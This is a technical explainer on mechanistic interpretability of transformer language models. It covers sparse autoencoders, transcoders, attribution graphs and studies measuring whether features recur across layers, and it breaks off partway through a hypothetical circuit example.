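# Features that persist across layers: from crosscoders to cross-layer transcoders

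## Features, layers and circuits in a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Much of this work on language models relies on dictionaries, which are auxiliary networks that re-express the long vectors of numbers inside a model as a small set of active features. These features often correspond to concepts that a person can name. A language model has many layers, and researchers have usually trained a separate dictionary for each.

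That habit causes trouble even with a prompt as short as "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", an analogy completed by Denmark. The dictionary for an early layer has an active feature for Copenhagen, and so do the dictionaries for the next two layers. Tracing how the model gets from the city to the country therefore turns up the same city several times. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports a path of length seven consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, dictionaries whose features span several layers, are meant to merge such copies. Whether merging them also hides steps that the model really takes depends on how layers pass information to one another.

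### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. From then on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer changes it only by adding to it. Write $x^{\ell}$ for the stream at one position on entry to layer $\ell$. Then

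$$x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell} = x^{\ell} + \sum_h \text{attn}^{\ell,h}, \qquad x^{\ell+1} = x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}(x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell}).$$

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda describe the computation this way in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, following Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

The first equation is the attention step. Each attention head $h$ assigns a weight to the current position and every earlier one (these weights are the attention pattern), applies a fixed matrix to the vectors at those positions, and adds their weighted sum to the vector at the current position. Information moves between tokens only through attention. The second equation is the MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number,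 and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons. An MLP can perform lookups such as "Copenhagen, therefore Denmark".

Substituting each equation into the next shows that the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every attention head and MLP so far. A direction that layer 3 adds is therefore still there at layer 10 unless a layer in between adds a vector that cancels it, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

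### Superposition

Looking for concepts in single neurons mostly fails in language models, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Because these directions overlap slightly, features interfere, and an active feature looks like a faint activation of every feature it overlaps with. Interference is low when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because few of them are then active together. One of the toy networks had to store five features in two dimensions. When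 the features were dense, it kept the two most important and dropped the other three, but at 90% sparsity it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of this carries over to real networks. The case for directions is stronger still in the residual stream, because nothing in the architecture singles out its individual coordinates, so there is no reason to expect a concept to line up with one.

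### Two kinds of dictionary

If features are directions and there are more of them than dimensions, someone has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this by learning to rebuild a layer's activations from few ingredients. In its usual form, given for instance in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

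$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector $f(x)$ has one entry per feature and is much longer than $x$. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$. Its dot product with $x$, plus a bias, determines how strongly the feature activates. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature can be completely off. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder vector, the direction that the feature contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, forced the two vectors of each feature to be the same. They saw no loss of performance on residual-stream data and some loss on MLP data.

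Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f(x)\|_1,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second adds up the feature activations. With the first term alone, the autoencoder could reproduce its input without separating it into anything meaningful, as *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains. Raising $\lambda$ switches more features off and loses more information. There is also a loophole to close: an autoencoder could shrink its activations and lengthen its decoder vectors to match, which would lower the penalty for free, so Cunningham and colleagues held the length of each feature vector fixed.

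The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active per token. A dictionary of 16,000 features with an L0 of 50 describes a typical token with 50 nonzero numbers. Training commonly penalizes the sum of activations instead of L0, because a count has no useful gradient. This also penalizes strong activations, so the reconstructed magnitudes come out too small. Shi and colleagues describe several later designs that avoid this problem, including TopK, which keeps a set number of the largest activations, and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature and penalizes L0 through an approximate gradient. An L0 figure means little without the reconstruction error, since a dictionary can always lower one by letting the other rise.

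In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied an SAE to a one-layer transformer and, according to Anthropic's summary, decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. That count describes the dictionary, whose size the researchers choose, and is weaker evidence about the model. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues that gives further reason for caution: SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

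A per-layer transcoder (PLT) has the same architecture and a different target. It takes the input $x$ of one layer's MLP and tries to predict that MLP's output:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PLT}} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z(x)\|_1.$$

L0 now counts the nonzero entries of $z(x)$. The encoder vector is a direction in the MLP's input and the decoder vector is a direction in its output, so there is no reason to expect the two to match. For example, a transcoder feature could read the direction for Copenhagen and write the direction for Denmark, whereas an SAE feature is meant to detect and reconstruct the same thing.

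Changing the target does not seem to make the features harder to understand. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained at layer 15 of the 410-million-parameter model Pythia-410M, shuffled them, and judged each without knowing its origin. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's, a difference too small to mean much with samples of that size. To measure fidelity, they replaced the real MLP output with each dictionary's output and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. At comparable L0, the transcoders matched or beat the SAEs on all three models they tried. The developers of Gemma Scope, a large open collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, reported the reverse across six layers of the 2-billion-parameter version. Shi and colleagues note that both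 groups name tuning as a possible cause, so it remains unsettled which method has better fidelity.

### The effect of one feature on another

It is hard to trace how SAE features before an MLP produce the features after it, because the MLP has thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and a typical SAE feature involves a great many of them. Researchers can measure the effect of an earlier feature on a later one by altering the earlier feature or taking a gradient, but the result holds only for the input they tested. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that drives a later feature on one sentence. This doesn't show whether English surnames would also drive the later feature, or whether the later feature stays off in some sentences where the Polish one is active.

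A transcoder bridges the nonlinearity. Its features take over the job of the MLP's neurons, and between the output of one transcoder and the input of a later one there is, along the residual stream, nothing except addition. Let a source feature $s$ have activation $a_s$ and decoder vector $d_s$, and let a target feature $t$ in a later layer have encoder vector $e_t$. The source adds $a_s d_s$ to the stream. The target takes the dot product of $e_t$ with the stream. The direct effect of $s$ on $t$ is therefore

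$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, e_t^{\top} M d_s,$$

where $M$ is the linear map that carries a vector from the source's layer and position to the target's. For two features at the same position, the path along the residual stream has $M$ equal to the identity, and the effect is just $a_s(d_s \cdot e_t)$. The activation depends on the prompt. The dot product comes from the trained weights alone and is the same for every prompt.

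In a simplified example, the residual stream has three dimensions (real ones have hundreds or thousands) and normalization is ignored. A Copenhagen feature at layer 3 has activation 4 and decoder vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). A Denmark feature at layer 7 has encoder vector (0.5, 1.0, −0.3). Their dot product is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, so the direct effect is 4 × 1.1 = 4.4. If everything else in the stream contributes −0.9 and the Denmark feature's bias is −1.5, the total before ReLU is 2.0, and the feature activates at 2.0. If the Copenhagen activation is halved, the direct effect falls to 2.2, the total becomes −0.2, and the Denmark feature is off. The direct effect is a linear contribution to the pre-activation, and the threshold is applied afterwards, so a large direct effect does not prove that the source made the target fire.

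If the Denmark feature sits at a later token, the contribution must pass through an attention head. Suppose the head gives weight 0.5 to the Copenhagen position and its matrix swaps the first two coordinates. The decoder vector arrives as 0.5 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) = (0.4, 0.3, 0), its dot product with the encoder vector is 0.5, and the effect is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. When there are several routes through different heads and layers, $M$ is the sum over all of them.

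Attention weights depend on the stream, as does the normalization step that rescales it before each layer reads it. Researchers therefore record the values of both on the given prompt and hold them fixed. This makes every direct effect linear for that prompt, but it shows only what information moved between tokens and doesn't explain why it moved.

These numbers are exact for the transcoders, but their accuracy for the model depends on how well the transcoders approximate its MLPs. Shi and colleagues observe that the derivation gives no bound on how much approximation errors can distort the effects.

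### Circuits and attribution graphs

In this field, a circuit originally meant a part of a network whose nodes are directions in activation space and whose edges are the weights between them. Later authors have used the word more loosely. Here, a feature circuit is a set of dictionary features together with the effects that connect them and produce some behaviour of the model. Dunefsky and colleagues find one by working backwards from a feature of interest. They compute the direct effect of every earlier feature on it, keep the few largest, and repeat from each of those, pruning the weaker paths as they go. They then merge the surviving paths into one graph.

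Feature circuits can be built without transcoders. Shi and colleagues describe work by Marks and colleagues (2025), who used SAE features and estimated the connections between them with approximate interventions. On subject-verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M, about 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted in detail were smaller and recovered far less, with a faithfulness score of 0.21. Removing the part of the residual stream that the SAEs failed to reconstruct also severely disrupted the model.

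An attribution graph represents the whole calculation for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues use four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the features active at each position, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes. An error node represents the difference between an MLP's actual output and the dictionary's prediction of it. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to an error node ends there unexplained. Each edge's weight is a direct effect, computed as above, and the weights of the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, apart from any bias. With the error nodes included, the graph's arithmetic reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly, though this alone does not show that the model works by the same steps.

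Ameisen and colleagues report that these graphs can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, and that their default pruning removes about nine in ten nodes while losing roughly 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes often remain. When the features come from per-layer transcoders, each node represents one feature from one layer's dictionary at one token position. The dictionaries for layers 4 and 5 share no term in their training losses, so nothing links a Copenhagen feature in one to a Copenhagen feature in the other, and each gets its own node. Ameisen and colleagues group related nodes by hand into "supernodes". They tried to automate this, for instance by clustering decoder vectors, but found no method that covered all the cases they needed.

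## Measuring whether a feature recurs from layer to layer, 2021 to 2026

A person who reads the words that activate the Copenhagen features in neighbouring layers finds the same city each time, so the features look like copies. To count copies across a whole model, researchers need a rule that a program can apply, and the count depends heavily on the rule they choose.

One option is to compare directions. If two features have decoder vectors $d_i$ and $d_j$, their cosine similarity is

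$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This needs only the weights of the two dictionaries. Another option is to compare activating tokens: run a large amount of text through the model, record both features' activations on every token, and correlate the two records. It is also possible to compare effects, by switching a feature off and recording what changes further on. In practice most experiments of this kind have asked something narrower, namely whether switching off the earlier feature weakens the later one.

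These criteria can give different results. A feature might fire on "Copenhagen" in both layers while its direction changes between them, which is called feature drift. The correlation is then high but the cosine similarity is low. A feature's direction can also stay the same while fewer words activate it. And two features can fire on the same tokens without either depending on the other, if something else drives both.

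### One dictionary for every layer

In the earliest of these measurements, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) fitted a single dictionary to activation vectors pooled from every layer of BERT, a 12-layer language model. Each feature therefore has the same direction in every layer by construction, so there is no need to match features across layers, only to measure where each one is active.

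For each feature and each layer, Yun and colleagues averaged the 1,000 largest activations and plotted the result against depth. The curves were fairly smooth. Features for individual words peaked early and faded slowly, and more abstract ones built up over several layers.

A feature's meaning could change across layers even when its direction stayed the same. One feature responded at layer 0 to the word "left" in all its senses. By layer 4, its strongest activations were all on "left" as a verb, as in leaving, and a simple classifier using only this activation could identify the verb about as accurately as a version of BERT fine-tuned for the task. Another feature came to represent unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)". At layers 4 and 6, it responded to parentheses and numbers, and none of its 200 strongest activations were on unit conversions. Unit conversions made up 64.5% of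 them at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. This change can be detected by comparing the tokens that activate the feature, but not by comparing directions alone.

The curves also don't show whether a feature persists on any particular token, since the strongest activations at layer 3 and at layer 4 may come from different sentences. To study this directly, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one SAE on the residual stream of every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. They worked mainly with Pythia models between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The SAE kept the 32 strongest features for each vector and reconstructed the stream about as well as SAEs trained on single layers. Lawson and colleagues expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. Most features were active at many layers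 when measured over 10 million tokens, but on a single example sentence most were active at only one layer.

To put numbers on this, they turned a feature's activations on one token into a distribution over layers. If $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the activation of feature $j$ on token $t$ at layer $\ell$, then

$$P(L = \ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}.$$

The variance of the layer index $L$ is zero when a feature is active at only one layer and grows as its activity spreads across layers. Averaged over features, the variance of $L$ for a single feature across all its tokens was 54 to 88% of the total variance, so most features appear at widely separated depths. The variance for a feature on a single token was only about 1 to 10% of its variance across tokens.

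The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems that features are active at only one layer per token. Suppose a feature is equally active at five adjacent layers of a 24-layer model. The variance of its layer position on that token is 2. If activity as a whole is spread evenly over the 24 layers, the total variance is about 48, and a feature with 70% of that has a variance of about 34 across tokens. The ratio is 2/34, or 6%, which is in the middle of the reported range. The percentages are therefore compatible with activity over several layers, and the case for single-layer activity rests more on the plots for the example sentence. The fixed limit of 32 features may also make activity look briefer than it is, because a feature that drops from 30th to 35th place between two layers is counted as inactive.

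If directions drift, a dictionary with fixed directions has to use different features for the same concept at different layers, which would also produce short runs. Lawson and colleagues checked for this with the tuned lens, a set of linear maps that translate each layer's activations into the form that the last layer uses. With the lens applied, a feature's activity on a single token spread over somewhat more layers. The share of variance that a feature covered across tokens fell to between 37 and 41%, but the overall pattern stayed the same. They also looked for duplicate features in the shared dictionary, which should appear as pairs of decoder vectors with high cosine similarity, and found few.

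Neither check rules out drift. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, which doesn't require it to align individual features. Copies of a feature whose directions had drifted far apart would not show up as similar pairs.

### Separate dictionaries compared by their tokens

Comparing features from separately trained dictionaries by the tokens that activate them avoids the problem of drift, because a feature can change direction and still count as the same. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, using public SAEs with 24,576 features per layer. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and compared every feature with every feature in the next layer, about 6 billion pairs. Their main measure was the Pearson correlation between activations. They also computed how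 often the later feature fired when the earlier one did (sufficiency), how often the earlier one fired when the later one did (necessity), and how much the sets of tokens that activated each feature overlapped.

Some features recur almost perfectly. One chain for the idea of panic runs from layer 0 through layer 5, and the last feature listed still has a close match in layer 6:

| Layer | Correlation with its match in the next layer | GPT-3.5's description, shortened |
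|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | panic and anxiety |
| 1 | 0.99 | intense fear or alarm |
| 2 | 0.99 | the word "panic" |
| 3 | 0.99 | fear or distress |
| 4 | 0.98 | urgency or crisis |
| 5 | 0.96 | the concept of panic |

The descriptions vary far more than the activations do. Someone who read only the descriptions might think "urgency or crisis" and "the word 'panic'" referred to different features, though the features they describe fire on nearly the same tokens. Balcells and colleagues used such mismatches to catch wrong descriptions. For example, GPT-3.5 had labelled a feature that fires on the letters "ria" as a geographical location.

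Chains like this are not typical. Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as passed through if some feature in the next layer correlated with it at 0.95 or above, as disappearing if none did, and as appearing if it matched no feature in the previous layer that closely. At every layer, more than half the features appeared or disappeared, and in the late layers about 80% did.

The threshold of 0.95 came from a small experiment in which a person judged whether pairs of descriptions near a given correlation meant the same thing, then raised or lowered the threshold accordingly. It is very strict. If two features are rare and simply on or off, and the later one fires only on tokens where the earlier one does, their correlation is roughly the square root of the share of those tokens on which the later one fires. A later feature that fires on 90% of the earlier feature's tokens and nowhere else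 therefore scores about 0.949, and the earlier feature counts as having disappeared.

Some of the turnover in GPT-2 small probably consists of features that changed in this way. A layer-2 feature responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related layer-4 feature responds mainly to evidence in court. Two layer-1 features for current events and states both lead to a single layer-2 feature for the word "currently". A threshold for near-identity cannot detect what carries over in either case.

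A feature might also seem to disappear because the next layer's SAE failed to learn it. The feature would then remain in that SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the residual stream that the SAE doesn't capture. Balcells and colleagues tested this by taking features with no good match in the next layer and projecting that layer's error onto the features' decoder vectors. If the error contained these features, the projections should have been larger when the features were more active. The researchers saw no sign of this and suggested that the features no longer exist downstream, possibly because they had split or merged.

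The test supports the narrower claim that the error does not contain the missing features along their old directions. It would miss a feature whose direction had changed. It also doesn't rule out that the next SAE represents the same vector with a different combination of features, in which case the information is still in the stream and only the dictionary entry is gone. This is plausible because layers only add to the stream, though nobody measured it here.

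Correlation is also weak evidence that the earlier feature produces the later one. Balcells and colleagues tested this by sampling pairs at every level of similarity, setting the earlier feature to zero, and recording the average change in the later feature. They restored the SAE's reconstruction error so that it would not distort the result. More similar pairs had larger effects on average, but the relation was weak. One possible reason is redundancy. If two earlier features can each trigger the later one, removing only one changes nothing, so the test can't detect its contribution.

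### Matching features by their weights

Comparing billions of feature pairs over millions of tokens takes a lot of computation, and in principle the weights of the two dictionaries already contain the directions. Balcells and colleagues tried cosine similarity between decoder vectors but dropped it because the first results were unpromising. Two studies of a larger model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, had more success comparing weights. Both used the public Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer.

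Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, looked for the best one-to-one pairing between the features of two layers. Their method compares the encoder vectors, decoder vectors and biases of the two SAEs, though the decoder vectors alone did about as well. For these it finds the pairing $\pi$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i \left\| \theta_i^{A} d_i^{A} - \theta_{\pi(i)}^{B} d_{\pi(i)}^{B} \right\|^2,$$

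where $d_i^{A}$ is a decoder vector in layer $A$ and $\theta_i^{A}$ is the threshold above which that feature activates. The thresholds are there because the residual stream grows longer with depth and the thresholds grow with it. Multiplying each decoder vector by its threshold puts the layers on a realistic scale, and this improved the matches.

GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, then compared the written descriptions of paired features and labelled them as the same, possibly the same, or different. It labelled almost no pairs "same" up to about layer 10, after which the share rose. Balagansky and colleagues also followed features forward from layers 10, 12 and 20, and found that similarity declined gradually and stayed substantial for about five layers.

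Balagansky and colleagues attribute the poor early matches mainly to uneven sparsity, since the early SAEs differ widely in L0 and choosing SAEs with more similar values improved the results. Uneven sparsity can explain only part of the problem, because the L0 values they list jump between 59 and 141 over the first five layers but stay between 68 and 73 from layer 5 to layer 9, where matches labelled "same" were still rare. The descriptions may also be part of the problem. The paired features fired together less often in the early layers, but the rate did not drop to zero, which suggests that some pairs matched better than their labels indicated.

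In another test, they skipped a layer. They encoded the stream with one layer's SAE, moved each activation to its partner in the next layer, and decoded with the next layer's SAE. From layer 10 onwards, this made the model's predictions only slightly worse. But in a closer check at layers 20 and 21, passing on the earlier SAE's reconstruction without any matching harmed the predictions even less. The test is therefore stronger evidence that a single late layer changes the stream very little than that individual pairs are correct.

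One-to-one pairing also gives every feature a partner even when no good match exists, and if two features merge into one, only one of them can be paired with the result. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues dropped this restriction in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), so several features can share a match. For each feature in the residual stream after a layer, they found the decoder vector with the highest cosine similarity in the stream before that layer, in the layer's MLP output, and in its attention output. In a comparison between layers 14 and 15, this simpler method predicted the later layer's activations better than the one-to-one pairings did.

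The three similarities can suggest where a feature came from. One layer 7 feature, related to particle physics, had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with a feature in that layer's MLP output. Its nearest match in the residual stream before the layer was a feature for dark matter, with a similarity of only 0.30. Laptev and colleagues interpret this as the MLP changing something already there.

They then checked whether the matches were active on the same token. If only the match in the earlier stream was active, they counted the feature as carried over. If none of the three was active, they labelled it "from nowhere", which was the largest group across their four datasets. They thought sporadic activations or matching errors might explain this. Features carried over from the stream became more common from about layer 16, and features with an active match only in the MLP became rarer after layer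 18. The same feature could fall into different groups on different tokens, so "carried over" describes a feature's activation on a particular token.

Laptev and colleagues tested causes more directly than Balcells and colleagues had, by subtracting the matched feature's vector from the stream and recording whether the later feature switched off. Removing the nearest match worked much more often than removing one picked at random from the five nearest, so cosine similarity carries causal information. But removing one match often failed to switch the later feature off, and in many cases the feature stayed on even after every identified source was removed. Some of the success is also nearly automatic, because when two features have nearly the same direction, subtracting the earlier vector removes much of what the later feature reads, whatever the layer between them does. The test shows that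 the later feature depends on that vector, but not that the two features play the same role.

There is some evidence that features that match across layers often do different work. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word and removed them at every depth of several models. In Gemma 2 2B, removing such a feature in the last quarter of the layers lowered the model's score for that word 13 to 30 times as much as removing one in the first quarter. Early removals disturbed the layers that followed far more, though some of that difference is expected because an early feature has more layers after it. The study also compared groups of features at different depths, not matched copies of the same feature. Still, two features could match in direction and in the tokens they respond to, yet do different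 work because one comes earlier.

### How far the method explains the disagreement

Cho and colleagues also counted recurring features by direction, treating two features as a match if their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. For GPT-2 small they used the same SAEs as Balcells and colleagues, so the two criteria can be compared on the same model and dictionaries. From layer 0 to layer 1, 86.8% of features had no match. From layer 1 to layer 2 only 16.0% had none, and in later layers 60 to 70% persisted.

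About a fifth of the features in the late layers carry over when matched by the tokens that activate them, and about two thirds do when matched by direction. Turnover is highest late in the model when features are compared by tokens, but at the very start when they are compared by direction. The panic feature has a correlation of 0.97 across that first step. A plausible explanation is that the first layer rewrites the identity of each word into new directions, so the same words activate a feature whose direction has changed. This is inferred from two separate sets of results, as neither group reported both measures for the same pairs.

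The thresholds explain much of the remaining difference between the two counts. A cosine similarity of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, and the layer-7 physics feature and its dark-matter predecessor would just qualify as a match. Laptev and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5 when they needed chains reliable enough for changing a model's behaviour. A correlation threshold of 0.95, by contrast, rejects a feature that has lost a tenth of its tokens. Because the cosine rule is so much looser, the two counts would differ even if directions and tokens always changed together.

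Even two measures of direction can rank models differently. Cho and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of features in Gemma 2 2B's later layers lacked a match, so by this measure Gemma appears more stable than GPT-2 small. But Gemma appears much less stable when the 50 main directions of each dictionary are compared as a group. GPT-2 small scored about 0.92 in later layers and Gemma about 0.51, on a scale where 1 means that adjacent layers share these directions completely.

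Some of the mismatch arises because two SAEs trained on the same activations do not learn identical features. Dictionaries from adjacent layers would therefore not match perfectly even if the layer between them did nothing. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares pairs of SAEs for the same Gemini model that have the same number of features but differ in how many may be active at once. At a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more, 76% of features matched in dictionaries of 512 features, 72% in dictionaries of 4,096, and 50% in dictionaries of 32,768. These figures can't be subtracted from the results for GPT-2 small, because they come from a different model with a different threshold and reflect differences in sparsity as well as training randomness. But the 80% turnover that Balcells and colleagues found in late layers isn't corrected for the mismatch that SAE training alone produces,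 so the true turnover is probably lower.

One disagreement does look like a difference between the models, or at least between their dictionaries. All three groups that studied Gemma 2 2B found better matches in later layers than in the earliest ones, using different methods. In GPT-2 small, persistence declines with depth after the first step, whether features are compared by direction or by tokens.

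Recurrence also depends on the type of feature. Cho and colleagues found that features for single words persist 2.7 times as strongly, on their measure, as features with mixed meanings. Panic and Copenhagen, the examples where recurrence looks most complete, are both close to single words, so their recurrence should be stronger than that of most features.

Many features recur from layer to layer, but not all do. GPT-2 small contains long chains of near-identical features, and every link of the panic chain passes even the strict threshold of 0.95. It is much less certain how common such chains are, because published figures for the share of features that recur across a single step between late layers range from about 20% to more than 95%.

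## Why features recur, and what that does to a circuit graph

Comparing features across layers shows how often they recur, but not why. A feature might recur because no layer removed it from the residual stream, because later layers keep writing it, or because several layers each compute part of it. The cause matters for reading a circuit graph because some kinds of graph fill with duplicates in all three cases, while others do so only in some.

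One equation covers every possibility. Let $u$ be a vector of length 1 in the direction of the Copenhagen feature, and let $o^{j}$ be everything that layer $j$ adds to the stream, through its attention heads and its MLP together. Since layers only add, the amount of Copenhagen in the stream $k$ layers after layer $\ell$ is

$$u \cdot x^{\ell+k} = u \cdot x^{\ell} + \sum_{j=\ell}^{\ell+k-1} u \cdot o^{j}.$$

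The first term is the amount already present at layer $\ell$, and the sum is what later layers contribute. The explanations differ on how large this sum is and what produces it.

### Copying

In the simplest case, the sum is close to zero. An early layer writes the vector for Copenhagen, no later layer adds to it or cancels it, and it stays in the stream without any neuron maintaining it. SAEs trained on the stream at layers 4, 5, 6 and 7 can each find the vector because it is in the data they learn from.

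Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) found in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* that most features' directions drift substantially between layers, even across layers where the feature stays strong. Copying alone would leave a feature's direction unchanged. They took this drift as a sign that the stream does not just relay features passively, though they present the work as preliminary.

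### Amplification

Copying has another limit, which applies even when the direction stays the same: the stream usually gets longer with depth. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, its length grows by an average of about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which is exponential growth. Because normalization brings the stream to a standard length before each layer reads it, what a later layer receives depends on the feature's share of the stream. If nothing adds to the feature, that share shrinks:

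$$\text{share after } k \text{ layers} = \frac{\text{original share}}{1.045^{k}}.$$

Suppose an MLP at layer 5 writes a Copenhagen vector of length 10 into a stream of length 100, so the vector is 10% of the stream's length. By layer 21 the stream's length has grown to about 202, and the vector, still 10 units long, is about 5% of it. By layer 41 the stream's length is about 488, and the vector is about 2% of it. To stay at 10%, the vector would need to be about 49 units long, so later layers would have to add a total of 39 units, nearly four times what layer 5 wrote.

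In this rewriting, called amplification, a later MLP reads the Copenhagen direction and adds more of it. The terms in the sum are positive because the feature was already there.

As the stream grows in length, a feature that isn't amplified fades relative to it, but this doesn't prove that models amplify features. A later layer could instead read the faded direction with larger weights. Some measurements count against this as a general solution, because the weights that write to the stream grow with depth while those that read from it stay about the same size. Growth also varies between models. It is faster than exponential in GPT-2 small, while in some EleutherAI models the stream gets shorter over some layers. The 4.5% figure is an average for one model and may not hold for others.

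Fading may also be useful. A layer that receives only a rescaled version of the stream can't easily compute the exact vector to subtract to erase an old feature, but it can write new features slightly larger than the old ones, so that the old ones matter less and less. This explanation for the growth is plausible but not established. If it is right, the model would need to amplify only the features it still uses many layers later.

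An experiment on GPT-2 XL is consistent with this. When each layer can read only what the last $k$ layers wrote, the model's prediction loss is close to 9 for very small $k$ and falls towards its normal value of 3.14 as $k$ grows, improving fastest between about 10 and 25 layers. So the model depends heavily on what recent layers wrote and less on what older ones did. The experiment doesn't show whether this is because old features no longer matter or because later layers have refreshed the ones that do. It also becomes a weaker test as $k$ increases, since a limit of 25 layers changes nothing for the first 25.

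The Copenhagen path in the analogy prompt is more direct evidence. Ameisen and colleagues describe it as a case of amplification, in which many similar features activate each other in sequence. They saw it in a graph built from transcoders, so it shows that the transcoders amplify Copenhagen, but it does not necessarily show that the model's own MLPs do.

### Cross-layer superposition

Two layers can also write the same feature without either of them responding to the other. Leaving out attention, the stream after two layers is

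$$x^{\ell+2} = x^{\ell} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}(x^{\ell}) + \text{MLP}^{\ell+1}\big(x^{\ell} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}(x^{\ell})\big).$$

The second MLP receives everything the first one received, plus the first one's output. If this output makes little difference to the neurons that matter for some feature, the last term is roughly $\text{MLP}^{\ell+1}(x^{\ell})$, and the two MLPs act like a single one with twice as many neurons. Lindsey and colleagues describe such layers as "almost parallel branches", with an extra connection from the earlier one to the later one.

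Their argument then builds on ordinary superposition. If two layers are nearly parallel, the neurons that represent a feature don't all have to be in the same layer. Layer 8 might write 60% of the Denmark vector and layer 9 the other 40%, both working from the Copenhagen vector that was in the stream before layer 8. Lindsey and colleagues think this could be quite natural when a model has more layers than the computation has steps. For example, an 18-layer model could spread each step of a two-step problem over several layers.

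Cross-layer superposition is a hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues observed that many features build up gradually over several layers, as the hypothesis would predict, but they point out that amplification could also explain this, with one layer computing the feature completely and the next strengthening it. They say more research, ideally circuit analysis, is needed to distinguish the two explanations.

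Researchers could in principle distinguish these cases by removing the Denmark vector that layer 8 writes. If layer 9 was amplifying that vector, layer 9's contribution should shrink or disappear. If layer 9 was computing Denmark from Copenhagen, its 40% contribution should remain. A real feature could easily give a mixed result, because the later layer can read both the original inputs and the earlier layer's output.

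The distinction also affects what a dictionary for one layer can learn. Each MLP's output contains a complete version of the vector when one layer computes a feature and the next amplifies it, but neither output has to be interpretable on its own when the two layers share the computation. For example, layer 8 might write part of the Denmark vector along with interference from other features, and layer 9 might write the rest and cancel the interference. Dictionaries trained on each MLP separately would have to represent two imperfect fragments.

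### Thirteen nodes for three features

Lindsey and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how persistence complicates a graph. Features 1 and 2 are in the residual stream by layer $L$. The MLPs in layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into feature 3, which is active when both 1 and 2 are. All three features are still present at layer $L+4$. For instance, feature 1 could be Copenhagen, feature 2 "the answer should be a country", and feature 3 Denmark.

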